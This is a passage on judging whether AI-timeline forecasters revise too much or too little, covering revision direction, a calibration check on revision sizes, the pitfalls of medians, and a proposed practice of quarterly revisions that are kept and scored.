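### Responsiveness or overreaction

After METR's report, thezvi worried that some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but he thought many of the other forecast revisions were overdue.

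The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to predict, so a long run of revisions in one direction suggests reacting too slowly, and constant reversals suggest overreacting. From April 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast later three times and then, on one milestone or another, earlier three times. A single reversal in six moves fits slow reaction better than overreaction. But if each move had been equally likely to go either way, there would still be a 19% chance of seeing at most one reversal.

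The size of the revisions can also reveal overreaction. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the squared revisions to a forecast, including the final jump to 0 or 1, should add up to p(1 − p) on average over many questions, where p is the first forecast. For a first forecast of 27%, this is about 0.20. Someone who moved between 27% and 49% every quarter for two years would reach 0.39 before the question resolved. This would be a sign of overreaction if it happened on question after question.

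Medians can make a revision look larger than it is. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Because the probability is spread over so many years, shifting ten percentage points of it to earlier dates would make his median about eight months earlier. The probability of the event by a fixed date, such as the end of 2028, is a steadier measure to track.

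Some revisions come from further thought rather than new evidence. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster said where his views fell between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then corrected himself after thinking more carefully and said his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

Revising once a quarter, as the AI Futures Project plans to do, seems about right, with an extra revision whenever one of the signs crosses its threshold. The forecaster should keep every old version, with its date and the reason for each change, and score them all on the same questions. If the later versions score no better than the original after a few dozen questions, the revisions were probably mostly noise.
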